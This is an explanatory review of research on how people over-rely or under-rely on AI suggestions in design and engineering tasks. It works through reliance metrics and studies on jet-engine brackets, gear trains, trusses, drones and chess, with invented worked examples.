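# Over-reliance on AI assistants in design and engineering: when people defer to suggestions and when they challenge them

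## What does it mean to rely too much on an AI when a design task has no single right answer?

People who design parts, products, interfaces and software now use AI tools that propose designs, recommend options and give advice. Over-reliance means accepting an AI suggestion that is wrong, or worse than what the person would have done alone. Under-reliance means rejecting a suggestion that is right, or better than what the person goes on to do. Parasuraman and Riley called these errors misuse and disuse of automation in 1997, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. But most of the research concerns tasks with a known correct answer, and design tasks rarely have one.

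Suppose an engineer needs a bracket to hang an accessory on the casing of a jet engine. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) gives this as a sample task for AI design agents. The bracket must be a single solid piece of titanium, no bigger than 203 by 152 by 102 millimetres and as light as possible, that withstands four load cases without permanent deformation after a fan blade breaks off. (A load case specifies the forces on a part and the points that hold it, for use in a structural calculation.) The engineer types in the limits, and a program returns an odd-looking bracket that weighs a third less than the last one the engineer drew for such a job. The stress plot beside it is green all over. The engineer has to decide whether to use it.

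The program here is a generative design tool, which produces candidate designs from goals and limits the user specifies. Many such tools search for designs by varying the shape, calculating how each variant performs, and keeping the better ones to vary again. Full structural calculations are slow, so the software may run only a few and train a quick approximate model on the results, a shortcut that *The impact of AI on engineering design procedures for dynamical systems* (2024) describes. The output is often several designs to choose from. *Engineering.ai* (2025), a platform that splits engineering work among several AI agents, produced nine designs for one part, each with a different balance of stress and weight, and none was better than another on both.

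Chat assistants reply to designers' messages using large language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text. An assistant may recommend an alloy, point out a weak joint, or list arguments for two options without recommending either.

### How a bracket differs from a quiz question

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. One question was about the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The human players guessed nitrogen, then saw that one AI teammate suggested carbon with 93% confidence and another suggested nitrogen with 87%. They kept nitrogen and were right. The researchers could score every such decision because they had the correct answer and a record of the first guess, the AI suggestions and the final answer. Teams passed up a correct AI answer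 in 3.9% of their opportunities to use one, and dropped a correct answer of their own for a wrong AI one in 1.7%.

Designing the bracket is an open-ended task, meaning that it has many acceptable solutions, and engineers judge them on several criteria that can conflict. Removing material saves weight but tends to reduce stiffness. *SimJEB* (2021), a collection of jet engine brackets with simulated performance, sorts the brackets into design categories, and every category has at least one bracket among the best trade-offs between mass and stiffness. So an engineer who rejects the AI's bracket for one of a completely different shape may be just as right as an engineer who accepts it.

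Because the result is so hard to grade, it helps to consider it separately from what the person did. Reliance is something a person does, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) stress in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, whereas trust is an attitude. A customer can distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice. Deference here means adopting an AI suggestion without judging it on its merits, whether or not it turns out to be good. Challenge means questioning, testing, altering or rejecting one.

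An engineer can defer to an AI without over-relying on it. One who sends a suggested bracket to the machine shop without opening the load cases has deferred, even if the load cases happen to be correct and the part works for twenty years. If the engineer does the same with another bracket, but a colleague has entered one of the forces in the wrong direction and the part cracks, the same behavior is also over-reliance. An engineer can also over-rely without deferring, by testing a suggestion thoroughly, accepting it, and losing the part to a fault that no available test would have revealed. Many challenges are misplaced too. Someone who spends a week questioning a good bracket, then rejects it and builds a heavier, weaker one, has under-relied.

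*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by how the decision turned out, and strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether relying was a sound policy to begin with. Ibrahim and colleagues would judge open-ended work by outcomes, so that a person over-relies if they rely on the model and don't achieve the desired result. That is practical, but it means a careful engineer who misses an undetectable fault has over-relied, while one who never opened the load cases and got lucky has not.

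Three ideas from psychology recur in explanations of why people rely on AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. An engineer shows it by believing the green plot over a hand calculation that disagrees. Algorithm aversion is distrust of an algorithm after seeing it err, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015. In *Who's Sense is This?*, Cheng and Houben (2026) compare only two earlier studies and infer that people lean towards aversion when a bad decision would have serious consequences and towards algorithms when little is at stake. Cognitive offloading is letting a tool do thinking that one would otherwise do oneself, and it is not always a mistake. *Offloading Score* (2026) measures it as the fraction of work steps a person saves compared with an estimate of the same job done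 by humans alone, and treats heavy use as appropriate for people who were using an AI tool to learn about unfamiliar coding tasks.

### The standard measures

Where there is an answer key, Schemmer and colleagues offer the cleanest way to measure both errors. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Only the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong count, and they go into two ratios:

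*Relative AI reliance* = (cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

*Relative self-reliance* = (cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the first answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Each runs from 0 to 1. Whatever relative AI reliance lacks of 1 is under-reliance, and whatever relative self-reliance lacks of 1 is over-reliance.

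In a hypothetical example, an engineer judges whether each of 100 brackets will pass a strength test. An AI gives its verdict, the engineer gives a final one, and a laboratory then breaks the brackets to find out which verdicts were correct.

| Engineer's first verdict | AI's verdict | Brackets (invented) | Engineer's final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switched on 12, kept own on 8 |
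| Right | Wrong | 10 | Kept own on 7, switched on 3 |
| Right | Right | 60 | Kept own on all |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept own on all |

Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and the engineer under-relied on the AI in the other eight cases. Relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, and the engineer over-relied on the AI in the other three.

Alone, the engineer would have been right on 70 brackets and the AI on 80. Together they were right on 79. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and would have been right on 80 brackets, one more than the engineer who weighed the advice. How people rely on AI and how well they decide are separate quantities, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate them. Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter standard and call reliance appropriate only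 when the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. This pair doesn't meet that standard, because the AI alone would have been right on one more bracket.

The last row of the table shows ten mistakes that the engineer and the AI both made. The two ratios leave these out because nobody can tell whether the AI swayed the engineer or just agreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies by Raees and Papangelis (2026), shows that an older scoring method counts all such shared mistakes as over-reliance. By that method, the engineer over-relied thirteen times instead of three. Anyone comparing rates across studies needs to know which method the researchers used.

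People can be much better at rejecting wrong AI advice than at accepting correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, people who started out wrong switched to the AI's answer only 29.59% of the time when it was correct, while people who started out right kept their answer 71.87% of the time when the AI was wrong. That is a lot of under-reliance, given that their own first answers were right only 55.5% of the time on a two-way choice. Some of the wariness may have been sensible, though, because the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, far above its normal error rate of 14%.

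A study that reports only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can make a failure look like a success. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. With explanations that included examples, people followed the AI more when it was right (higher relative AI reliance) than with explanations that listed the features behind the advice. They also followed it more when it was wrong, which lowered their relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

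### Where the ratios stop working

Calculating either ratio requires knowing who was right. If the engineer would have drawn a stiff bracket of 0.9 kilograms and the AI proposes a more flexible one of 0.7, and both pass, neither is wrong, so the case doesn't belong in either denominator. Both ratios also require the person's answer from before they saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies had people answer first (20 of the 22 also tested lay people or crowd workers, not professionals in the field). Design work seldom goes in that order. The engineer often sees the AI's bracket before having one in mind, so there is no independent opinion to compare it with.

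Over-reliance is even harder to identify in a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chat has no single moment of acceptance, because the assistant's influence builds up over many turns, and that a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) describes the same problem with essays, where the student and the tool produce the text together and nothing marks any part of it as right or wrong.

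Some measures of reliance do not require a correct answer. One is the weight of advice, which Campagner and colleagues (2026) include among their formulas. It is the distance between a person's first and final answers, divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. If an engineer plans a wall 4 millimetres thick, the AI suggests 6 and the engineer settles on 5, the weight of advice is one half. But the formula needs a first answer, and it needs each answer to be a single number, which a bracket design is not. Researchers can get a first answer by having the engineer draw a bracket before seeing the AI's. The engineer has then already done the thinking that a deferring engineer would skip, so the experiment no longer shows what happens when the engineer sees the AI's design first.

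If over-reliance means producing a design "worse than what the person would have done alone", it is hard to identify in any one engineer, because nobody can observe how an engineer who designed a bracket with AI would have designed it without AI. A comparison group working without AI can show whether designs got better or worse on average, but not which engineers over-relied.

### What researchers measure instead

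When a design task has no single right answer, researchers can still measure some over-reliance by planting bad suggestions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people chatted with a language model about relationships for five days and then listed unusual uses for a paperclip. An AI window offered twenty suggestions, ten of which the researchers considered impossible. They measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions in each participant's list. A count of all accepted suggestions would have mixed the good ones with the bad. Models that drew on personal information about the user did not change the number of impossible suggestions accepted. People whose model remembered earlier chats accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible ten, but that analysis was not corrected for multiple tests.

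In an open-ended task, the "wrong" answers rest on the researchers' own judgment. Here they counted "starting a fire", "weighing down paper" and "picking a deadbolt lock" as impossible uses for a paperclip, but a participant who has seen a paperclip short out a battery could reasonably defend the first. The payment also makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers promised ten cents per plausible use and no penalty for copying, so participants lost nothing by including a doubtful item, except perhaps a bonus for a perfect list of twenty. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and researchers can detect under-reliance only if they also track what happens to the good suggestions.

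Engineering has an advantage here, since part of the brief is usually pass or fail. In one round of a redesign in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), all three candidates missed a stated limit. One had an inner diameter of 21.1847 millimetres where the minimum was 21.2491, a shortfall of about six hundredths of a millimetre. No engineer would see that by eye, but a computer finds it at once. Fok and Weld illustrate the general point with a maze, where checking a path that somebody has drawn is much quicker than finding one. Checking a bracket against its stated limits is similarly quick, but there may be no quick way to check whether it is a good bracket.

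A requirements check also can't catch a missing requirement or a wrong load case. The brief at the start of this section lists four static load cases, and a bracket can pass all four and still crack after years of vibration. In *High-Dimensional Stochastic Design Optimization by Adaptive-Sparse Polynomial Dimensional Decomposition* (2016), an optimisation program cut an engine bracket from an average of 3.02 kilograms to 0.48, but the brief also required a 99.865% probability that the bracket would last more than a million load cycles. Without that requirement, the static checks would not have shown whether the lighter bracket would wear out early.

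Researchers can use several criteria to rank the designs that do pass, but the order depends on how much weight each criterion gets. They may therefore count a difference in priorities as an error.

Another approach measures how closely the final work resembles the suggestion, regardless of quality. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story and write two pieces about it, an analysis and a retelling of the final scene. Each writer saw an AI suggestion for one piece and worked unaided on the other. The researchers compared every text with the AI's suggestion on shared words, grammatical structure, meaning, and positive or negative tone. They measured shared words by dividing the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Two texts that use 200 different words between them and share 20 score 0.10.

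As a baseline, the researchers also measured how closely the AI's suggestion matched texts by people who had never seen it, since two texts about the same story will be similar anyway. Similarity in meaning was 0.642 for these unaided texts and 0.676 for the aided ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Without the baseline, 0.676 would look like massive copying. Word overlap was 0.093 for unaided texts and 0.108 for aided ones, and agreement in tone was 0.040 and 0.092. Most of the effect came from the analysis, where the AI had supplied a complete answer; for the retelling, it had supplied only an outline. Because the task and the type of help changed together, their effects cannot be separated.

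Welzel and Vincent rightly call what they measured adoption rather than over-reliance. They had vetted every suggestion for accuracy, so there was no bad advice to accept. A similarity score can also be the same whether a writer copied blindly or agreed after careful thought. Design fixation, in which a person stays close to an example without noticing, can raise the score even though the person never decided to accept anything. The score can also be low when a designer takes the AI's whole concept and redraws it from scratch.

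Researchers can use conversation logs to see whether people think before they accept a suggestion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources, because high reliance with little checking may signal over-reliance even when the usual measures look fine. *Offloading Score* adds a four-point scale for how users engage with the model's output. These measures come closest to capturing deference itself, but not every question is a challenge. "Which bolt does this take?" is a request for information, and a user can ask five sharp questions and then accept the design without reading the replies. Much of the checking also happens outside the chat. An engineer who downloads a bracket design without comment, runs a separate simulation overnight and shows the result to a colleague has challenged the design thoroughly, but the log records only the download.

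## How often do engineers follow a design that an AI recommends?

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments with jet engine brackets. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) showed 90 people pairs of brackets and asked them to pick the better one in each. What they described as an optimisation model recommended one bracket in each pair. The model was simulated, and the researchers had ranked the brackets beforehand and chosen which suggestions would be good and which bad.

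In August 2021, 33 participants considered the bracket's mass and its maximum displacement, the furthest that any point on it moves under load. In November 2023, another 57 people also considered how long the bracket would take to 3D-print. All 90 had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics, but only five were working professionals, so "engineers" here mostly means engineering students.

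Participants could rotate each bracket on screen, see how it deformed under the worst load, and read its mass and displacement off a graph. The researchers warned them that the AI's suggestions might be wrong. Each person judged 30 pairs of brackets. The AI recommended the better bracket in 15 pairs and the worse one in six. In the other nine, the brackets ranked equal and the recommendation was arbitrary. Excluding these ties, the AI was right 71% of the time. The researchers wanted it to be fairly accurate because an earlier study had found that engineering designers soon lost confidence in an AI that was right 20% of the time, but not in one that was right 80% of the time.

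### How the researchers ranked 381 brackets

The brackets came from *SimJEB*, a collection of designs that people drew by hand for a General Electric competition in 2013. To judge which of two brackets was better, Nandy and colleagues needed a ranking that accounted for every criterion. They used non-dominated sorting, which five invented brackets are enough to illustrate.

| Bracket (invented) | Mass | Maximum displacement | Set |
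|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 kg | 0.9 mm | 1 |
| B | 0.9 kg | 0.3 mm | 1 |
| C | 0.6 kg | 1.0 mm | 2 |
| D | 1.0 kg | 0.5 mm | 2 |
| E | 1.1 kg | 1.1 mm | 3 |

One bracket beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Nothing beats A, the lightest, or B, the stiffest, so these two form the top set. Among the other three, C and D are unbeaten, because only A beat C and only B beat D, so they form the next set and E comes last.

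The 381 brackets fell into 21 sets with two criteria but only 11 with three, because each extra criterion is another on which a bracket can outperform one that would otherwise rank above it. The largest set grew from 38 brackets to 88. The researchers treated brackets from the same set as equals. For pairs with a better and a worse bracket, they picked designs at least four sets apart.

A higher-ranked design isn't necessarily better on every objective. A ranks above D in the table, but D is stiffer, and an engineer who cares most about stiffness could sensibly prefer D. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), a tutorial on the procedure, describes the solutions in each set as dominating those in the next, which isn't always true.

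### How often people took the advice

The table shows how often the median participant chose the recommended bracket. Half of the 2023 participants also saw an example bracket meant to explain the suggestion.

| Suggestion | Pairs per person | 2021, two criteria | 2023, three criteria | 2023, three criteria and an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Incorrect | 6 | 17% | 33% | 17% |
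| Arbitrary | 9 | 78% | 45% | 44% |

With only six bad suggestions per person, the difference between 17% and 33% is the difference between falling for one and falling for two.

Nandy and colleagues conclude that people followed the AI less often than expected when one bracket was better than the other. Across the 21 such pairs, the median participant chose the recommended bracket 57% of the time in 2021 and 62% of the time in both 2023 groups, compared with the 71% the researchers had expected. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance (Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, W = 24.0, p < 0.001 in 2021; W = 40.0, p = 0.00056 and W = 35.0, p = 0.00013 in 2023).

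But 71% is an odd benchmark. Someone who always picked the better bracket would agree with the AI 71% of the time, because that is how often the AI was right, while someone who always followed the AI would agree 100% of the time. The median accuracy in both experiments was about 76%. A participant who ignored the suggestions and picked the better bracket 76% of the time would agree with 76% of the good suggestions and 24% of the bad ones, or 61% overall, which is close to the observed rate. Nandy and colleagues interpret the shortfall from 71% as algorithm aversion, but ordinary mistakes by people who ignored the AI would look the same.

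There is little sign that the AI's advice changed people's choices on these pairs. If people had relied on it, they should have chosen the better bracket more often when the AI recommended it than when the AI recommended the other one. In 2021, people instead chose the better bracket 73% of the time with good advice and 83% with bad advice (W = 152.0, p = 0.02). That difference disappeared in a second analysis, which modelled each choice separately and allowed for differences between people and between pairs. Neither 2023 group showed a difference (p = 0.50 and p = 0.39). However, the good and bad suggestions came with different brackets, so if the pairs with good advice were harder, that could have hidden a real effect.

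Whatever the cause, participants under-relied on the AI, rejecting about a quarter of its good suggestions. They would still have done slightly worse by following it every time, since they were right on 75% to 76% of these pairs and the AI on 71%. The study did not measure how well they would have chosen without the AI. It also did not record their first answers before they saw the advice, so the two standard reliance ratios cannot be calculated.

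Some of these refusals may not have been errors. In 2021, participants were less willing to accept a "correct" suggestion when it was lighter but bent more, and there was a similar pattern in the 2023 data. The ranking gave mass and displacement equal weight, but several participants put strength first because the part was for an aircraft. Others considered how stress was distributed through the bracket, which was not part of the ranking. One participant realized that the AI weighted everything equally, disagreed, and scored poorly as a result, though an engineering manager might well have preferred that participant's choices.

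### When neither bracket was better

When two brackets are equally good, people should choose the recommended one about half the time if the recommendation has no influence, so these ties help show whether it does. Following an arbitrary suggestion in a tie isn't over-reliance in the strict sense, because the recommended bracket is no worse.

In 2021, participants chose the bracket the AI suggested 78% of the time, or on seven pairs out of nine (W = 5.0, p < 0.001). They followed the suggestion mostly when the two brackets differed a lot, with one much lighter and the other much stiffer. When the brackets were nearly identical, the split was closer to even. This suggests that people used the AI to settle trade-offs they couldn't settle themselves. One of the most accurate participants described doing this if the points on the graph were too close or unclear: "I may go with the Model's suggestion".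 Participants who followed more of the arbitrary suggestions also tended to do better on the other pairs, though the correlation was modest (0.36, p = 0.04).

With three criteria, the effect disappeared. The two groups chose the recommended bracket 45% and 44% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.56 and p = 0.22). Nandy and colleagues suggest that two criteria gave people too few reasons to choose, and that the third added one. Many of the 2023 participants said they considered the criteria in a fixed order, and one who scored 90% used the third to decide when the other two were close.

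That may be right, but there is little evidence for it. The two experiments used different people and different brackets, and ChatGPT was released in the two years between them. The definition of a tie also matters. When the researchers re-ranked the brackets so that near-misses counted as ties, people still over-used arbitrary advice when there were two criteria. With three criteria, the rate was above half under one definition of a near-miss and below half under the other, and the stricter definition left only four tied pairs to analyse.

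Even the 78% figure calls for caution, because there were only nine pairs and everyone seems to have seen the same bracket recommended in each. If the randomly chosen recommendations happened to be the more attractive brackets, people would have chosen them anyway. Most participants took the recommended bracket even when it was the more flexible of the two, which counts against the simplest version of this concern. A control group choosing from the same nine pairs without advice would have settled the question.

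### Did an example help?

Half of the participants in the 2023 study saw a third bracket beside the pair, described as a similar design that the AI had considered in making its suggestion. The researchers hoped that people would infer from these example-based explanations how the AI judged designs. They found no significant effect on how often people followed suggestions or chose the better bracket. When asked whether the examples had helped, 15 people said yes and 14 said no.

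Example-based explanations have worked better outside design. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people guessed incomes and sorted biographies. Those given AI advice and examples were more accurate than those working without AI, significantly for the biographies and marginally for the incomes. That comparison includes the benefit of the advice itself, whereas Nandy and colleagues used a harder test, comparing advice plus an example with advice alone.

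The bracket examples were also poor explanations. The researchers chose them at random from the same set as the recommended bracket, so an example could have a completely different shape, mass and displacement and still count as "similar". One participant complained of seeing little connection between the example and the part. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions when it helps people verify the advice, and knowing that the AI also recommends a third bracket does little to show which of the first two is better. A more convincing example might not help either, because examples can also lead people to follow bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* cites a study in which domain experts were especially prone to this.

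### Taking the top pick in a gear train

Participants in a gear design study seem to have deferred more readily. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design*, Ataei, Matejka and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to design the cheapest gear train that met a set of requirements for a wind turbine. Two had designed gear trains before and had more than ten years of industry experience with computer-aided design (CAD). The other eight had three to ten years of varied engineering design and CAD experience.

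Each participant tried two versions of the tool for ten minutes each and was interviewed after each one. In Explore mode, the AI generated many complete gear trains to compare. In Copilot mode, the user built one gear train piece by piece, and at each step the AI ranked the possible next parts and their positions.

Some participants in Copilot mode took whatever was at the top of the list. One, who admitted to not knowing much about gears, said, "I am going to trust the AI". One of the two experienced designers also kept taking the top pick, and was frustrated and surprised when the AI rated all the possible placements as equally likely instead of identifying the best one. Yet the same designer told the interviewers, "I don't trust anyone to ever just make a decision for me", and turned down at least one top pick because it made the design needlessly complex. Another participant rejected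 a top pick as too expensive.

So experience didn't prevent deference, at least in this one designer. Ataei and colleagues didn't count how often people took the top pick, so it is unclear how common deference was. It is also unclear how often the top pick was a mistake. The AI ranked parts by how likely they were to fit the design so far and its targets for speed and position, but participants were supposed to minimise cost, so a top pick could fit well and still cost too much. Only one person met all the requirements in Copilot mode, against three in Explore mode, but that may be less because of misplaced trust than because most people had time to finish just one or two designs in Copilot mode.

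These two studies can't show whether people follow advice about gears more readily than advice about brackets, because one has rates and the other has anecdotes. In both, people turned to the AI when they couldn't tell the options apart. The experienced designer who wanted the tool to break a tie was in much the same position as the 2021 participants facing two equally good brackets, except that the bracket AI always recommended one of them.

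The bracket participants could also check the AI's recommendation themselves, because they had both designs and all the relevant numbers in front of them. Someone placing the third gear in a gear train may not find out for several steps whether it was a good choice. Several gear participants wanted to know why the AI recommended a part, which the tool didn't explain. Easy checking could explain why people relied on their own judgment about brackets, but neither study varied how easy it was to check.

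### More options, and designs that look wrong

The task was only partly open-ended, because participants had to choose between two brackets and couldn't reject both, alter one or ask for more. The bad suggestions were also fairly crude. In those cases the AI recommended a bracket at least four sets below the alternative, while real tools can make subtler errors.

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to choose the best of several drones that a generative AI had designed. The students received no recommendation. They saw each group of drones as 3D renderings, as performance figures, and as both together. The researchers defined the best drone by a formula that gave equal weight to hover time, cost and two measures of lift. The table shows how often students picked it.

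| Drones to choose from | Renderings only | Figures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | 1% | 48% | 30% |
| 16 | 1% | 41% | 24% |

In the two-drone problem, one drone hovered twice as long as the other, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less, but it looked odd, with propellers out of line with its body. Of the 155 people who chose this drone from the figures alone, 55 switched to the conventional one once they could see both. If the figures were right, they gave up a better AI design because of its looks, which is under-reliance. They had some reason to switch, though, because the instructions said that the designs might not work in real life and asked them to consider things the simulation had missed.

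The bracket participants always saw shapes and figures together, so their accuracy of about 75% may be due in large part to having only two options and clear graphs. Someone choosing among sixteen designs has a weaker opinion of their own and might follow an AI's recommendation more often, but Xu and colleagues couldn't test this because they gave no recommendations. Their comparison of group sizes is also rough, because each size came with different drones and a different brief.

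Designers may not be free to ignore the AI at work. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) is a study of an online advertising company where an AI predicts how well each advert will perform. The company requires its graphic designers to keep revising an advert until its predicted score beats that of the best one already running.

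## What makes a designer accept one suggestion and reject the next?

The bracket experiments recorded how often people followed an AI, but not why they accepted one suggestion and rejected the next. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied this by changing an AI's accuracy partway through a design task without telling the participants. After every decision, the researchers asked participants to judge the AI's ability and their own.

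### Designing a truss with an AI that changes

*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) describes a task in which 100 mechanical engineering students worked on trusses, which are frames of straight bars joined at their ends, as in many bridges. Each of 30 problems showed a truss at some stage of its design, and the student had to choose the next change that would most improve its strength relative to its weight.

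The student first made a move alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and accepted it or made any other move. A message showed whether the final move had helped, and the student gained or lost five points. For half the students, the AI was right 80% of the time on the first 20 problems and 20% of the time on the last 10. For the other half, the rates were reversed.

Over the first 20 problems, the students' own first moves averaged −36 points in one group and −34 in the other, which works out at six or seven good moves out of 20. The good AI made 16 good moves and the bad one made four, so rejecting the good AI's suggestions was usually a mistake, as was accepting the bad AI's. The task is more closed than most design work, though, because the researchers scored every move as right or wrong.

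To follow confidence from problem to problem, the researchers used a mathematical model in which each new experience changes the previous level. The simplest rule of this kind, which illustrates the idea but isn't necessarily the one they used, is:

*new confidence* = *old confidence* + *r* × (*latest outcome* − *old confidence*)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *r* sets how strongly people react to each outcome. If confidence is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, a failure lowers it to 0.4 and a success raises it to 0.6. But *r* can differ between failures and successes. If someone's *r* is 0.2 for failures and 0 for successes, three failures would lower their confidence from 0.5 to about 0.26, and later successes would not raise it.

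According to Carnegie Mellon University's project summary, *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, the students' confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. This could lead to under-reliance, since designers may keep rejecting suggestions from an AI that started badly and then improved.

The AI's accuracy made no difference to students' self-confidence at first, but their self-confidence fell when the accuracy changed, whether the AI got better or worse. Students were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had more confidence in the AI, and less likely if they had more confidence in themselves.

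Surprisingly, students became less sure of themselves after the AI improved, perhaps because comparing themselves with it was discouraging. But their self-confidence was already falling before the switch. On a scale where 0.5 means "neutral", it went from 0.49 to 0.43 with the good AI and from 0.47 to 0.39 with the bad one over the first 20 problems. The AI's accuracy then changed for every student, so the study had no comparison group for estimating how far self-confidence would have fallen without a change.

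### Feeling weak and being weak

Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan also compared the students with one another, using only the first 20 problems. With the bad AI, students who were less confident in themselves accepted more of its suggestions. The pattern held even for the confidence they reported before the first problem, so their lower confidence can't simply have resulted from following bad advice.

Students' ability made no detectable difference to how often they accepted suggestions. The correlation between unassisted score and acceptance rate was −0.04 with the bad AI (p = 0.77) and −0.03 with the good one (p = 0.85), though with 50 students per group, the researchers could have missed a modest link. In the group with the bad AI, the students who relied on it were those who felt weak at designing trusses. They weren't necessarily the weaker designers, because self-confidence and ability were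 mostly unrelated in that group.

When the AI was bad, students with more ability tended to get higher final scores (a correlation of 0.33, p = 0.018). With the good AI, neither self-confidence nor ability was significantly linked to acceptance or to the final score. Chong and colleagues suggest that the good AI's advice was attractive enough that students stopped considering their own ability.

The researchers also describe the students as overconfident, which is less convincing. The students rated themselves slightly below neutral on average, and there is no reason to equate "neutral" with getting half of the moves right. The researchers also miscalculate when they convert an average score of −36, on a range from −100 to 100, to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It should be 0.32.

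### Blaming oneself for the AI's mistakes

The companion experiment used chess. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), Chong, Zhang and colleagues found that players' self-confidence drove whether they accepted or rejected the AI's moves. A poor AI lowered that self-confidence, which did not happen in the truss study.

In *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess worked through 30 positions where the right play forces checkmate in four moves. For each position, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. A good suggestion was the best move a strong chess program could find, and a bad one was the seventh best, which the researchers made sure was always harmful. The AI's accuracy switched between 80% and 20% after problem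 20, as in the truss study.

A player with the bad AI could get into a cycle:

1. The AI suggests a harmful move and the player accepts it.
2. The player reads "This move was disadvantageous." The message concerns only the final move, so the player never learns whether the first move was any good.
3. The player takes the failure as a sign of their own poor chess and loses self-confidence.
4. Having less self-confidence, the player is more likely to accept the next suggestion.
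5. The AI is wrong four times out of five, so that suggestion is probably harmful too, and the player is back at the second step.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* calls this a vicious cycle. The researchers recorded whether each player's first move was good but didn't tell the players. If they had, some players would have seen that they had given up a better move. That might have broken the cycle at the third step, but the experiment didn't test this.

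The truss results support only half of the cycle. Students with little self-confidence accepted more suggestions from a bad AI, but the bad AI didn't lower self-confidence more than the good one did over the first 20 problems. So the evidence for self-blame comes from chess. Self-blame is plausible in design too, where feedback is often just as ambiguous. An engineer whose bracket cracks in a test may not know whether the fault was in the AI's shape or their own load cases.

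### Does expertise help?

Knowing a subject and knowing when to use an AI seem to be separate skills. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, teams that were good at answering questions tended to reject correct AI suggestions, while weak teams tended to accept wrong ones. Middling teams balanced these two errors best. With only nine teams, one or two unusual ones could have produced this pattern. In design, the Carnegie Mellon group reports that high-performing teams designing trusses did worse with AI.

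The trivia players got better at using AI with practice. When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams sided with the correct one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. The questions changed from round to round, so some of the improvement may not come from practice. But players saw within seconds whether an answer was right, while a designer may wait months to find out whether a suggestion was good.

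Confidence with technology may have a different effect from confidence in one's own design ability. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students and found that those who trusted AI more and used it more routinely tended to reflect less. The link was stronger among confident students who were keen on technology. This is a correlation, and students who dislike reflecting may be quicker to adopt AI. In the truss study, confident students relied less on a bad AI, but the researchers there asked specifically about confidence in designing trusses. Both findings can hold because someone can be very comfortable with new software while being unsure of their engineering.

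### Which mistakes put people off?

AI tools sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. A mistake on an easy task might damage trust more than one on a hard task, because a designer who sees an AI miscount four bolt holes may wonder what else it gets wrong.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool make ten attempts, in which the researchers had planted one, three or five errors. The errors were in the simplest diagrams for some participants and in the most complex for others.

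Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on a series of new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure how much they expected from the tool.

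More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen them on hard diagrams bid 25, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.161). However, in an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors if the errors had been on easy diagrams.

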